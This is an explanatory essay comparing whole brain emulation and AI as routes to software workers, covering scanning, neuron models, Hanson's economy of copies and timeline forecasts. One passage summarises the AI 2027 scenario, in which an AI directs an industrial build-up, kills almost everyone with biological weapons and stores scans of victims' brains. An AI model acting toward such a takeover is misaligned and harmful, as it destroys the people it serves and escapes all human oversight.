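# Whole brain emulation and AI as routes to rapid change

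## What whole brain emulation is and how it differs from AI

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain as software. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a model from the scan, and run that model on a computer, where it should behave essentially as the original brain did. Science fiction writers usually call this uploading. According to Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes the research, nobody has yet produced a validated working model of any brain, even one with only a few hundred neurons.

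Whole brain emulation and AI could both produce software that does human work. Some writers once expected emulation to do so first, but AI has since advanced much faster. The question now is how soon emulation would follow once AI systems can do most of the research, and what it would add by then. Much of the answer depends on exactly what in the brain has to be copied.

### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

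A neuron is a cell that passes on electrical signals. It receives most of its inputs through branching fibres called dendrites, and these inputs change the voltage across its outer membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a pulse of about a millisecond that travels down a longer fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at synapses, tiny junctions where a spike typically releases chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary widely in how strongly they affect the next cell. Their strengths change with experience, and neuroscientists think learning and memory depend on those changes. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a brain and the synapses that connect them.

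The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) and most other sources. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) places 69 billion in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and only 16 billion in the cerebral cortex. The number of synapses is much less certain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, uses 170 trillion, or roughly 2,000 per neuron. But Zanichelli and colleagues cite 164 trillion for the neocortex alone, and estimates from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion for the whole brain. The 170 trillion figure is therefore a usable approximation, but it could be several times too low, and an emulation would need more memory if the true number is higher.

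### Emulation, simulation and imitation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish simulation from emulation, two words that people often use interchangeably. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by any means. An emulation matches them by "implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

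*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it, and expresses the distinction in symbols. A brain in state *x*(*t*) at time *t* moves to its next state by a rule *f*, so that *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)), where *I* is the input, and it produces the output *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A second system, with update rule *F* and output rule *G*, simulates the brain if it starts from a nearly matching state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f* when the states of the two systems are paired one to one, so choosing a *G* that makes the outputs match is not enough.

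No brain model could pass a strict version of this test for long. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny errors in the starting state grow until the model and the brain diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain. An emulation that met this standard would do things the person might well have done, but it would not predict what the person actually does.

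Several existing brain simulations resemble emulations but don't meet the definition. In *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), Lu and colleagues simulated 86 billion simple neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on a large cluster of graphics chips. They took the broad layout from medical brain imaging, which cannot show individual cells, and filled in the connections statistically. After tuning, the model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real brain-scan signals across the cortex. That is a respectable match for a simulation, but no synapse in the model corresponds to a synapse in a real brain. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, describes a more detailed simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It isn't an emulation either, because nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse connectome, so its wiring cannot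 be that of any particular mouse.

Modern AI is even further from whole brain emulation. Artificial neural networks took little from neuroscience beyond the idea of simple units joined by adjustable weights. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons compares language models to aeroplanes, which fly with jet engines and a metal frame and don't need feathers. Schons, a physician who led the 2025 survey, wrote it for general readers, but the comparison is fair because nothing in a language model's design depends on how the brain does the same job.

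A chatbot trained to imitate one person is the system most easily confused with an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up, because a diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain. An emulation, they argue, would recall the memory or report that there was none. This slightly overstates the reliability of human memory, since people also invent memories in good faith. A faithful emulation would presumably invent the same ones as its original.

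### The three tasks

Making an emulation involves three pieces of work: scanning a brain, building a functional model, and running the result.

The scan records the structure of one brain down to its synapses. Present methods require a dead brain, which technicians preserve with chemicals, slice, and image under microscopes. They then use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice, producing a map of the neurons and their connections called a connectome. Ideally, the map also records the chemistry of each connection.

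A connectome does not show what a neuron does with its inputs. That is the business of the functional model, the set of equations that say how neurons and synapses respond to input and change over time. One of the simplest, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, needs a single equation for each neuron:

τ · d*u*/d*t* = −(*u* − *u*₀) + *R* · *I*

Here *u* is the cell's voltage, *u*₀ its resting voltage, *I* the incoming current, *R* the resistance of the membrane, and τ a constant that sets how quickly charge leaks away. When *u* reaches the threshold, the model neuron fires and its voltage resets. Researchers find the values of such constants by recording from living cells. Zanichelli and colleagues count those recordings as a separate capability, though researchers use them to fit the functional model and then to check it.

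A full functional model also contains learning rules, which describe how synapses change with experience over minutes to weeks. Without them, the result is a frozen emulation, which can react but cannot learn or form lasting memories. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that it would behave plausibly for seconds or minutes. The scan and the functional model are each useless without the other, and the same memo compares the scan to the weights of an artificial neural network and the model to the rules by which the network computes and updates itself.

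To run the emulation, a computer stores the state of every neuron and synapse in memory and updates it, typically every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. The emulation also needs things to see and hear, and a virtual or robotic body to move. Researchers disagree about how closely this body must resemble the original. A close match may matter because motor skills are adapted to the original limbs and hormones affect mood and drive, but people who lose limbs or organs remain recognisably themselves.

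How much detail the scan must capture depends on whether the emulation is meant to reproduce a particular person. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and learning, from an individual emulation, which keeps most of one person's memories and skills. For an animal, their test is whether someone who knew the animal could recognise its emulation. A generic emulation might work with wiring pooled from several brains or partly guessed. It would not have anyone's education, so it would presumably need training before it could do skilled work.

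### Levels of detail

The definition leaves the level of detail open, and choosing it is the hardest decision in the field. A model can treat a neuron as a single point with one voltage, or it can track the molecules inside it. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions. The levels that matter most for emulation fall into five groups.

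| Level of detail | What the model follows | What the scan must capture |
|---|---|---|
| Point neuron | One voltage per cell, one strength per synapse | Which cells connect, and how strongly |
| Neuron with ion channels | Separate sodium, potassium and other currents through the membrane | Also the types and densities of channels |
| Multi-compartment neuron | Voltages and currents in each piece of the cell, from two pieces to thousands | Also the cell's shape, and where on it each synapse and channel sits |
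| Cell chemistry | Concentrations of transmitters, metabolites and proteins | Also the chemical contents of each part of the cell |
| Single molecules | The position and motion of each molecule | Everything, molecule by molecule |

Emulation is possible only if one of these levels is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation, meaning that at some level between atoms and the whole brain, one can ignore the finer workings and still get the behaviour right. Computers have this property, so an emulator for an old games console can copy its bits and logic and leave out the currents in its chips. Turbulent fluids lack it because small eddies keep altering large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that emulation would be infeasible if brains were like turbulence at every scale.

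The choice of level then determines how difficult all three tasks are. Suppose two synapses of the same size behave differently because they carry different receptor proteins. The functional model needs a term for receptors, which requires experiments to show how each type behaves. The scan has to identify the receptors at trillions of synapses, and the computer has to store and update the extra values. A team that discovered this only after scanning a human brain could not scan it again, because slicing destroys the brain.

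Coarser levels demand more understanding, because replacing a patch of tissue with a summary of what it does requires knowing what it does. Finer levels demand less understanding but far more data and computing. By Zanichelli and colleagues' figures, a point neuron takes between 4 and 40 arithmetic operations for each millisecond of activity, while one with explicit ion channels takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Simulations of single molecules rarely cover more than a few microseconds of activity, and nobody expects to run a brain that way. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for the whole human brain spanned fifteen orders of magnitude.

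Experts have not agreed on how much detail an emulation needs. At the 2007 Oxford workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's report, the consensus in an informal poll was a level between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry of metabolites and transmitters. Two participants thought something coarser might be enough, and two thought early emulations might have to simulate protein complexes. The neuroscientist Randal Koene, who took part in the workshop, later said the report was not really a roadmap because it laid out no concrete plan for reaching emulation. In an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014), he argued that the level of detail depends on how to work out what an unknown component computes, a problem the report had not explicitly addressed. More recently, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student working on brain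 mapping, says in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

There is no settled minimum standard for what counts as a brain emulation. In the web edition of their survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set a fairly low one: at least 95% of the neurons, an accurate connectome, a variety of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and timing precise enough to capture spikes. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons requires more for an emulation to be biologically faithful, including multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, interacting chemical signals and a virtual body. A frozen emulation, whose connections cannot change, could meet only the lower standard. Any forecast for "the first human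 emulation" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard the forecaster has in mind.

### AI and digital labour

To build a language model, AI developers start with random weights, have the model predict the next piece of text over an enormous body of writing, and adjust the weights to reduce its errors. They don't have to scan a brain or choose a level of biological detail, and they judge success by whether the system does the job. The text they needed was already on the internet, whereas data on living and preserved brain tissue come from a few thousand laboratories, one experiment at a time. State of Brain Emulation (2025), a short summary of the survey, calls the shortage of such data the main barrier to better brain models, ahead of hardware and algorithms.

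Partial success is also more likely to be useful in AI than in emulation. A mediocre language model can still draft letters and earn money that helps fund a better one, whereas a human emulation that is two-thirds right may be no use to an employer. An advantage of emulation is that if an emulation of a particular person works, its makers have a fair idea of its skills and character before they switch it on, because they knew the person.

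Either route could lead to digital labour, meaning workers that run as software. For AI, the milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do. Digital labour matters because it could multiply quickly. Raising and training a human engineer takes more than twenty years, while copying a digital one takes only as long as copying its files, and the copy starts with everything the original knew. A firm could set a thousand copies to work on a thousand problems at once, and with enough computing power it might run them faster than a person thinks.

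Ordinary economies can build machines quickly but cannot quickly add people, so each additional machine has fewer people to operate it. Once computers can also do people's work, investment in hardware adds workers as well as tools, and some of those workers can do research that improves the hardware and software. This growth still has limits, because every copy needs its own computing power and faster thinking does not speed up cell cultures or factories. An emulation that cannot learn would also be a poor worker, since it would soon lose track of a long task.

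Writers disagree about whether emulation will arrive before AI and how much it will matter. The oldest view is that emulation will be the first source of digital labour, because copying a brain takes less understanding than designing a mind. Others expect AI to come first and take over nearly all the thinking that human scientists do now, with human emulation following within years. Schons doubts that AI can speed up the physical work on brain tissue that much, and expects human emulation much later, probably decades from now. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations would matter little once AGI exists, because AI would do the same work far more cheaply. Some people who worry about advanced AI think emulation is a safer path worth speeding up, because an emulated person would have human values.

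## The case for emulation as the first source of digital labour

The economist Robin Hanson (1994) argued in *If Uploads Come First* that emulation could arrive before AI. He had spent nine years in AI research and suspected that designing a mind was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt. He compared emulation to porting software. A programmer who needs an old program to run on a new kind of computer can work out everything the program does and write a replacement, or can port it by translating it piece by piece, which takes a good knowledge of the programming language but very little knowledge of the program. Similarly, researchers emulating a brain would need to know how its small parts, such as cells and synapses, respond to their inputs, but not how billions of those parts add up to a mind.

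Hanson also expected good enough models of the brain's parts to exist, because ordinary physics and chemistry are local, so each part responds only to what reaches it. Brains also keep working through small disturbances, so small errors in a model should not matter much. Hanson accepted that finding the models might still be hard.

Sandberg and Bostrom made the same argument in more detail in 2008. They wrote that emulation requires knowing how a piece of cortex is wired and how it responds to signals, which is logically separate from knowing why it is organised that way. Suppose that the brain combines the features of an object into one perception by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. An accurate model of the cells would produce the rhythm even if its makers had never heard of the theory. Researchers would still need some understanding of the whole to decide which data to collect and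 to recognise a working emulation.

They also thought that emulation had a better-defined goal than AI. A team can compare the resolution of its microscopes or the speed of its computers with what an emulation needs. In 2008 nobody had a similar measure of how far AI was from human ability.

Bostrom's later book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats emulation as one of five routes to intelligence far beyond human level, alongside AI, biological enhancement, brain-computer interfaces and better organisations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online summary of the chapter, Bostrom sees the number of routes as a reason to expect one of them to succeed. On this argument, emulation is a fallback if AI proves too hard, and it need not come first.

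### The 2008 roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom divide the work into two phases. In the first, researchers find out how much detail a model needs. They also test whether they can deduce what a cell does from its image, using nervous tissue whose behaviour they already know. This phase ends with an automated pipeline that takes in a tissue sample and produces a working model of that sample with little human help.

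The second phase applies the pipeline to larger and larger brains. It starts with part of a nervous system, such as a retina, and then the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. It then moves on to an insect or a snail, a mouse or a rat, a larger mammal, and finally a person. Animal emulations allow a simple test of memory. If experimenters train a snail before scanning it, its emulation should show the trained response.

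Sandberg and Bostrom thought no single technology had to be finished before the others could advance, but they expected some to get more support than others. Computers would improve anyway because companies and consumers buy them. Handling large volumes of brain tissue and measuring a cell's function from its image had few uses outside emulation, so those areas needed the most help. Late funding could fairly easily pay for more microscopes and computers, but it could not produce neuroscientific understanding as readily.

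They based their dates on computing power, the part of the problem with a long trend to extrapolate. For each level of detail, they estimated how much computing power a human emulation would need and when a million dollars would buy it.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year, on supercomputer price trends | Year, on ordinary computer price trends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
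| Ion channels and many compartments | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

A project with a billion dollars could start about 11 years earlier on the trend for supercomputers, or 19 years earlier on the trend for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if models with ion channels are detailed enough, and that emulations of simple mammals could come one to two decades sooner. These dates estimate when the hardware will be affordable, and emulation will be possible by then only if scanning and modelling are also ready.

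### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson's economic analysis starts with an investor offering an emulated contract lawyer a loan to buy the hardware for a copy of herself. The copy would have her skills but none of her possessions, and would repay the loan out of its wages. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living.

Suppose contract lawyers earn $200,000 a year. Running one copy of an emulated lawyer costs $30,000 a year in hardware, electricity and loan repayments, and the lawyer wants at least $10,000 more for a pleasant virtual life. Another copy is worth making whenever the wage is above $40,000, but each copy adds competition and lowers the wage, so copying stops at about $40,000. If a second emulated lawyer is content with $2,000 of comforts, her copies push the wage down to $32,000 and take most of the work. If the cost of running a copy then halves, the wage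 falls to about $17,000.

Copies could take over a profession even if most people refused to be copied. If a few lawyers agreed, and they could not collude to keep wages up, most of the profession would soon be copies of whoever accepted the lowest wage. Copies could also retrain, which would spread the effect to other trades. Hanson developed the idea in his book *The Age of Em* (2016), where "em" means an emulation. In a passage quoted by Econlib, he expects wages to fall to nearly the full cost of the hardware that runs an em. Total wealth would rise, so people who owned shares or land could live well without working. Hanson suggested taxing copies to compensate everyone else.

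Copyable workers would also let the economy grow much faster. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a short reply to a magazine's questions, Hanson says that a typical factory produces as much value in a few months as it cost to build. Factories cannot multiply at that rate today because their workers take decades to raise. If the workers were software running on factory-made hardware, factories could make everything needed to double their number.

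Suppose $100 billion worth of factories produce $19 billion of goods in the first month, and their owners keep reinvesting all the output in more factories and more hardware to run digital workers. The stock grows by 19% a month and doubles about every four months, so it is about eight times as large after a year and sixty-four times after two. With a fixed human workforce, eight times the machinery might yield only about three times the output. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) said the economy could double every month, every week or even faster.

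The four-month figure is the weakest part of this example. The value of a factory's output includes the materials it bought, and factories also depend on roads, power lines and other buildings. In a modern economy, all this capital is worth roughly three years of output, so reinvesting all output would double the capital in two or three years. To double in months, the new economy would have to do without most of that infrastructure, or use its cheap labour to build it at a small fraction of today's cost.

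Hanson's formal model is also slower than his talks suggest. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, adapts a standard equation for output:

*Y* = *A* · *L*ᵅ · *K*ᵝ · *M*ᵞ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. The exponents measure how strongly each input affects output, and Hanson sets α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02. General technology improves by 1% a year and the human population grows by 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. While people do all the labour, the economy's steady growth rate is

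(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) ≈ 4.3% a year,

and output doubles every 16 years. Once machines are cheap enough to replace people, labour becomes something that computer factories produce, so its exponent joins the one for computers:

(1% + 0.27 × 35%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) ≈ 45% a year.

Output now doubles in 18 months, and wages fall as fast as computer prices do. If customers insist on human workers for some services, so that human labour keeps an exponent of 0.05, output doubles in 27 months instead.

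Most of this acceleration comes from computers getting cheaper. If their price stayed constant, the second formula would give growth of only about 4% a year, even with every job automated, because Hanson cautiously assumes diminishing returns, so doubling every input less than doubles output. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, automating just a few per cent of labour's contribution is enough to make growth accelerate without settling at a steady rate. Even with diminishing returns, the result is sensitive to the exponents. When Hanson raised them by a fifth, and slowed general technological progress to keep growth before automation at its familiar rate, the doubling time with machine workers fell from 18 months to less than six.

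Physical capital matters for wages too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* applies the falling-wage argument to AGI and suggests that digital workers will multiply faster than the equipment they need. The world's computing supply doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be an enormous undertaking. If so, wages would fall because each worker has too little equipment, and the same shortage would slow growth. The most extreme fall in wages is therefore unlikely to accompany the most extreme growth in output.

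The argument depends on copies that can learn on the job, so frozen emulations would not be enough. The copies must also cost less to run than a person earns. Governments must allow copying or fail to prevent it, and hardware makers need enough energy and materials to keep expanding. Robots must do most of the physical work, since otherwise human manual labour becomes the scarce input.

### Copies that would cooperate

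Emulations might also work together better than people do. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, considers groups of related emulations whose members are willing to be deleted to serve the group's aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for insect colonies.

Emulations willing to be deleted would be valuable because a worker's productivity varies so much. People get tired and bored, and they sleep. A firm could save an emulation at its most alert, run a copy of that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. A firm could also try different training methods on thousands of copies, keep the best performers and delete the rest.

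Emulations that cared about their own survival would object to both practices. Shulman expects that some emulations would not object, partly because people already disagree about what survival requires. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

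Short lives would also keep values stable. A government could test one saved emulation exhaustively, staff an army or a police force with its copies, and replace each copy before experience changed its loyalties. Rival states could monitor a treaty with teams of copies from both sides, then reset the teams so they took no secrets home. Shulman thought these methods could prevent ruinous competition or produce a permanent totalitarian state. He expected superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market, because when wages are near subsistence, even a small advantage in productivity determines who can afford hardware.

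In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that contracts and property rights would capture most of these gains. An emulation could agree, before copying, on when the copy's life would end, without needing any special devotion to the group. Hanson added that copies in different jobs learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge that knowledge into one mind. A firm that keeps restarting its workers from a single template would lose this specialised knowledge. Hanson therefore expected somewhat larger organisations than today's, but none that spanned the world.

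The objection about lost knowledge is strong for long jobs but weaker for tasks of under an hour, which Shulman's productivity estimate covers. For these short tasks, contracts look like a poor substitute for loyalty, since a copy with an hour to live has little to lose by breaking one. Language models already work roughly as Shulman described, because each new conversation starts from the same saved weights. Their makers also did not have to find a willing volunteer.

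### How the forecasts fared

Sandberg later estimated probabilities for the arrival date in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), which simulated 100,000 futures. Each simulation randomly drew the level of detail emulation would need, a budget of between a million and a billion dollars, a path for computer prices, and dates when scanning and neuroscience would be ready. Emulation arrived when the last requirement was met. Among the runs that succeeded, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% arrived before 2040. Computing was the last requirement to be met in 56% of cases, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

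The order in which the required technologies mature affects how suddenly emulation would arrive. If computing comes last, the first emulation is expensive and animal emulations give years of warning. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be so cheap that a million dollars immediately pays for a huge number of emulations, which reached the billions in the model's more extreme runs.

The dates were sensitive to how the model treated computer prices. An earlier version used different price data and had a median of 2059. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that this version assumed computing costs would soon reach a floor. Sandberg then tried a curve with no floor, but it gave a median of 2115 because it followed the slow long-run trend and missed the faster progress after 2000.

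The inputs for scanning and neuroscience had even less support, and Sandberg acknowledged that the results were in many ways a combination of his own guesses. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, warned that most forecasts considered only a fraction of the technologies emulation requires, and that slow progress on any of the others could delay emulation.

Hanson expected AI to take far longer than emulation. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a blog post defending the premise of *The Age of Em*, he put emulation within roughly a century and AI two to four centuries away, or more. He based the AI estimate on past progress in the field's branches. He had also learned to distrust impressive demonstrations, because the ones that drew him from physics to AI in 1983 came to little.

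As of December 2026, AI does a growing share of research, and nobody has emulated a mammal. The forecasts for emulation itself could still be right, since Sandberg and Bostrom's date for simple mammals falls in the 2030s and Sandberg's model gave almost no chance of a human emulation by now. But the claim that emulation would come first was wrong, because AI advanced much faster than Hanson expected.

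The argument was wrong that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. Developers can train a language model without a theory of how thinking works, and they still cannot fully explain how the resulting systems reach their answers. AI therefore shares the advantage Hanson claimed for emulation. Cheap computing also helped AI immediately, whereas emulation still lacked other things it needed. In 2023, Lu and colleagues had enough computing power for a brain-sized simulation but no human connectome to load into it.

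Early language models did not change Hanson's mind. In his reply to the magazine, written when the text generator GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were current, he gave a median date of about 2150 for human-level AI and offered to bet against its arrival within thirty years. He still thought emulation "a bit more likely" than language models to get there first. His main evidence was that AI accounted for a tiny and slowly rising share of world income. Firms take time to adopt new systems, so this share lags behind what AI can do and was poorly suited to detecting a sudden advance. Hanson's 2026 talk *The Age of EM*, listed by the Foresight Institute, still had the same title as his book.

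Hanson's growth argument does not depend on emulation. In the 2012 talk, he derived copying, falling wages and rapid doubling from "robots in general", and his formal model covers any machine that can do human jobs. AI makes the argument simpler, since nobody has to find a skilled worker who is willing to be copied, and an AI system needs no income beyond its running costs. The argument remains untested. Hanson cited one projection that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025, but it is still growing by only a few per cent a year. That does not refute the model, because in it growth speeds up only after machines have taken over most jobs.

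The book's account of emulated society is harder to defend. Hanson told Klein, in *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, that it describes what happens if emulation is the first kind of cheap human-level AI. In his 1994 essay, he already expected the era of emulations to end once AI could compete on hardware costs. That era may never begin if AI is cheaper than emulation from the start.

Critics of Hanson's book objected that emulated researchers would invent ordinary AI within hours, leaving no era of emulations to study. Hanson calculated that the economy might have to double ten more times before that happened, which could take ten calendar months but feel like ten centuries to fast emulations. He argued that research progress rises more like the square root of the number of researchers, so a million times as many researchers would bring only a thousand times as much progress. He also noted that faster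 minds help least in fields where physical processes set the pace. Now that AI has come first, both limits apply to AI systems working on emulation.

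## How soon emulation would follow automated research

The timing of emulation now depends largely on how much AI can help neuroscience. Research is automated once AI does nearly all the thinking that human scientists do now. Some forecasters expect a century of technological progress in the following decade, which could bring human emulation within a few years of automation. Others still expect emulation to take decades from that point.

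### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The case that emulation would soon follow automated research starts from this general claim.

They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. The amount of thinking that AI systems can do grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing power available to run them multiplies by 2.5 while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold. GPT-3.5, for example, cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022. Less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents.

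MacAskill and Moorhouse then suppose that AI reaches parity with human researchers, meaning that all AI systems together can do as much research thinking as all human scientists. They expect this within two decades and think it could easily happen within one. If AI effort kept growing anywhere near 25-fold a year after parity, human scientists would contribute a negligible share of the research effort within two or three years.

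They use two scenarios for the decade after parity. In the conservative one, power shortages have already stopped training runs from growing, and AI does not set off a self-sustaining cycle of improvement in its own software. In the aggressive one, training runs continue to grow and AI does set off the cycle. They give this cycle roughly even odds.

| Growth over the decade after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
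|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | None | 1,000 times |
| Efficiency of AI algorithms | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Total AI research effort | 10 million times | 100 trillion times |

More effort does not bring proportionally more progress. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and the easier discoveries in a field tend to come first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a research production function, an equation from the economics of growth. A standard function of this kind is

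growth rate of technology = *a* · *R*ᵖ ÷ *A*ᵇ

Here *R* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and *a* is a constant. *p* is less than 1 because researchers duplicate some work, and *b* is greater than 0 because discoveries get harder to make.

Suppose research effort has long grown at a steady rate *n*, and then multiplies by a factor *F* over ten years. Solving the equation gives the number of years of ordinary progress that fit into that decade:

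*Y* = ln(1 + (*n* ÷ *r*) · (*F*ᵖ − 1)) ÷ (*p* · *n*)

where *r* = ln(*F*) ÷ 10 is the new growth rate of effort. The exponent *b* drops out, because today's rate of progress already reflects how quickly discoveries are getting harder.

With *n* at 4% and *p* at 1, a 600-fold increase in effort gives about 90 years of progress, and a ten-million-fold increase gives about 310. MacAskill and Moorhouse get similar results: a century for a 600-fold increase and more than three hundred years for their conservative scenario. With heavy duplication of effort (*p* at 0.5), the 600-fold increase gives only about 45 years, but the ten-million-fold increase still gives about 220. A century of progress in a decade would look easy if thinking were the only input to research.

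Research also needs experiments, equipment and time. To allow for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the increase in effort they require to 10,000-fold. Their conservative scenario is a ten-million-fold increase, a thousand times more than that. (They later give the conservative figure as ten billion-fold, which contradicts their own table, but the argument works with ten million.) The allowance for experiments is a guess. It also assumes that extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of experiments, which sceptics about emulation deny.

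### When the wait would begin

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known scenario of this kind, puts brain scanning in 2030. The scenario, from the forecasting group now called the AI Futures Project, has two endings. In the darker one, an AI that beats the best human AI researchers arrives in August 2027, and AI surpasses people at every cognitive task by December. AI systems then direct a huge industrial build-up, and by the end of 2028 factories produce a million robots a month. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

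Scanning therefore comes about two and a half years after superintelligence, and only after manufacturing has expanded enormously. The story doesn't specify how detailed the scans are, and nobody has run one as an emulation by that point. The scenario is also only one imagined path. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that its dates were roughly the authors' most likely ones, and that the authors' median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035.

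*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that, on measurable tests, AI advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later revised this figure to about 75%. At 65%, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

The group then shortened its forecasts sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November, every contributor predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. At roughly that point, an AI company would choose its AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

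The forecast changed after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for around 80% of the acceleration. It would not be surprised if the true speedup were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, so the new forecast depends on a rough estimate.

The milestone also concerns AI research, nearly all of which is done on computers, so an AI could reach it and still be unable to run a neuroscience laboratory. Emulation research requires something closer to the ability to beat top experts at virtually all tasks. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will have this ability before 2028. Even then, the AI would need equipment and robots or people to carry out its experiments.

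### Reasons to expect a longer wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years, but he doubts that emulation will come soon afterwards. Those 5 to 10 years start once AI is smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed, and can run as millions of copies.

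Amodei bases this prediction on his estimate that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of people make these discoveries, often later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. Amodei concludes that adding many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries at least tenfold.

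Amodei doubts that AI could achieve a hundredfold increase, because cells and animals develop at their own speed and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. He is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, but he is open to a thousand years' worth in five to ten, because many projects can run in parallel.

Amodei applies the same reasoning to neuroscience, where he expects cures for most mental illness. He writes that uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but that technological and societal challenges probably put it outside the 5-to-10-year window. This implies that human emulation is at least 50 to 100 years away at the ordinary pace of research, or that society would delay it, but he does not say which. He also says early in the essay that he wants to avoid a science-fiction tone, and mentions uploaded minds as an example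 of it. Amodei once built probes for recording from neurons, so his opinion is informed, but he gives no detailed argument for this estimate.

Schons estimates that a convincing model of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly's, could arrive in three to eight years. If that works, a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. These dates are optimistic, and Schons says the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years, to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. The dates are also for a generic emulation, and one of a specific individual would take longer.

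Schons expects AI to speed up some of this work enormously, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of interdependent steps. Chemistry and physics determine how long tissue takes to process. Researchers also learn much of the work by hand over years, specialised equipment is expensive, and work on human brain tissue raises ethical problems. A single discovery could add to the work, such as finding that a model needs hundreds of chemical labels for each neuron instead of a few.

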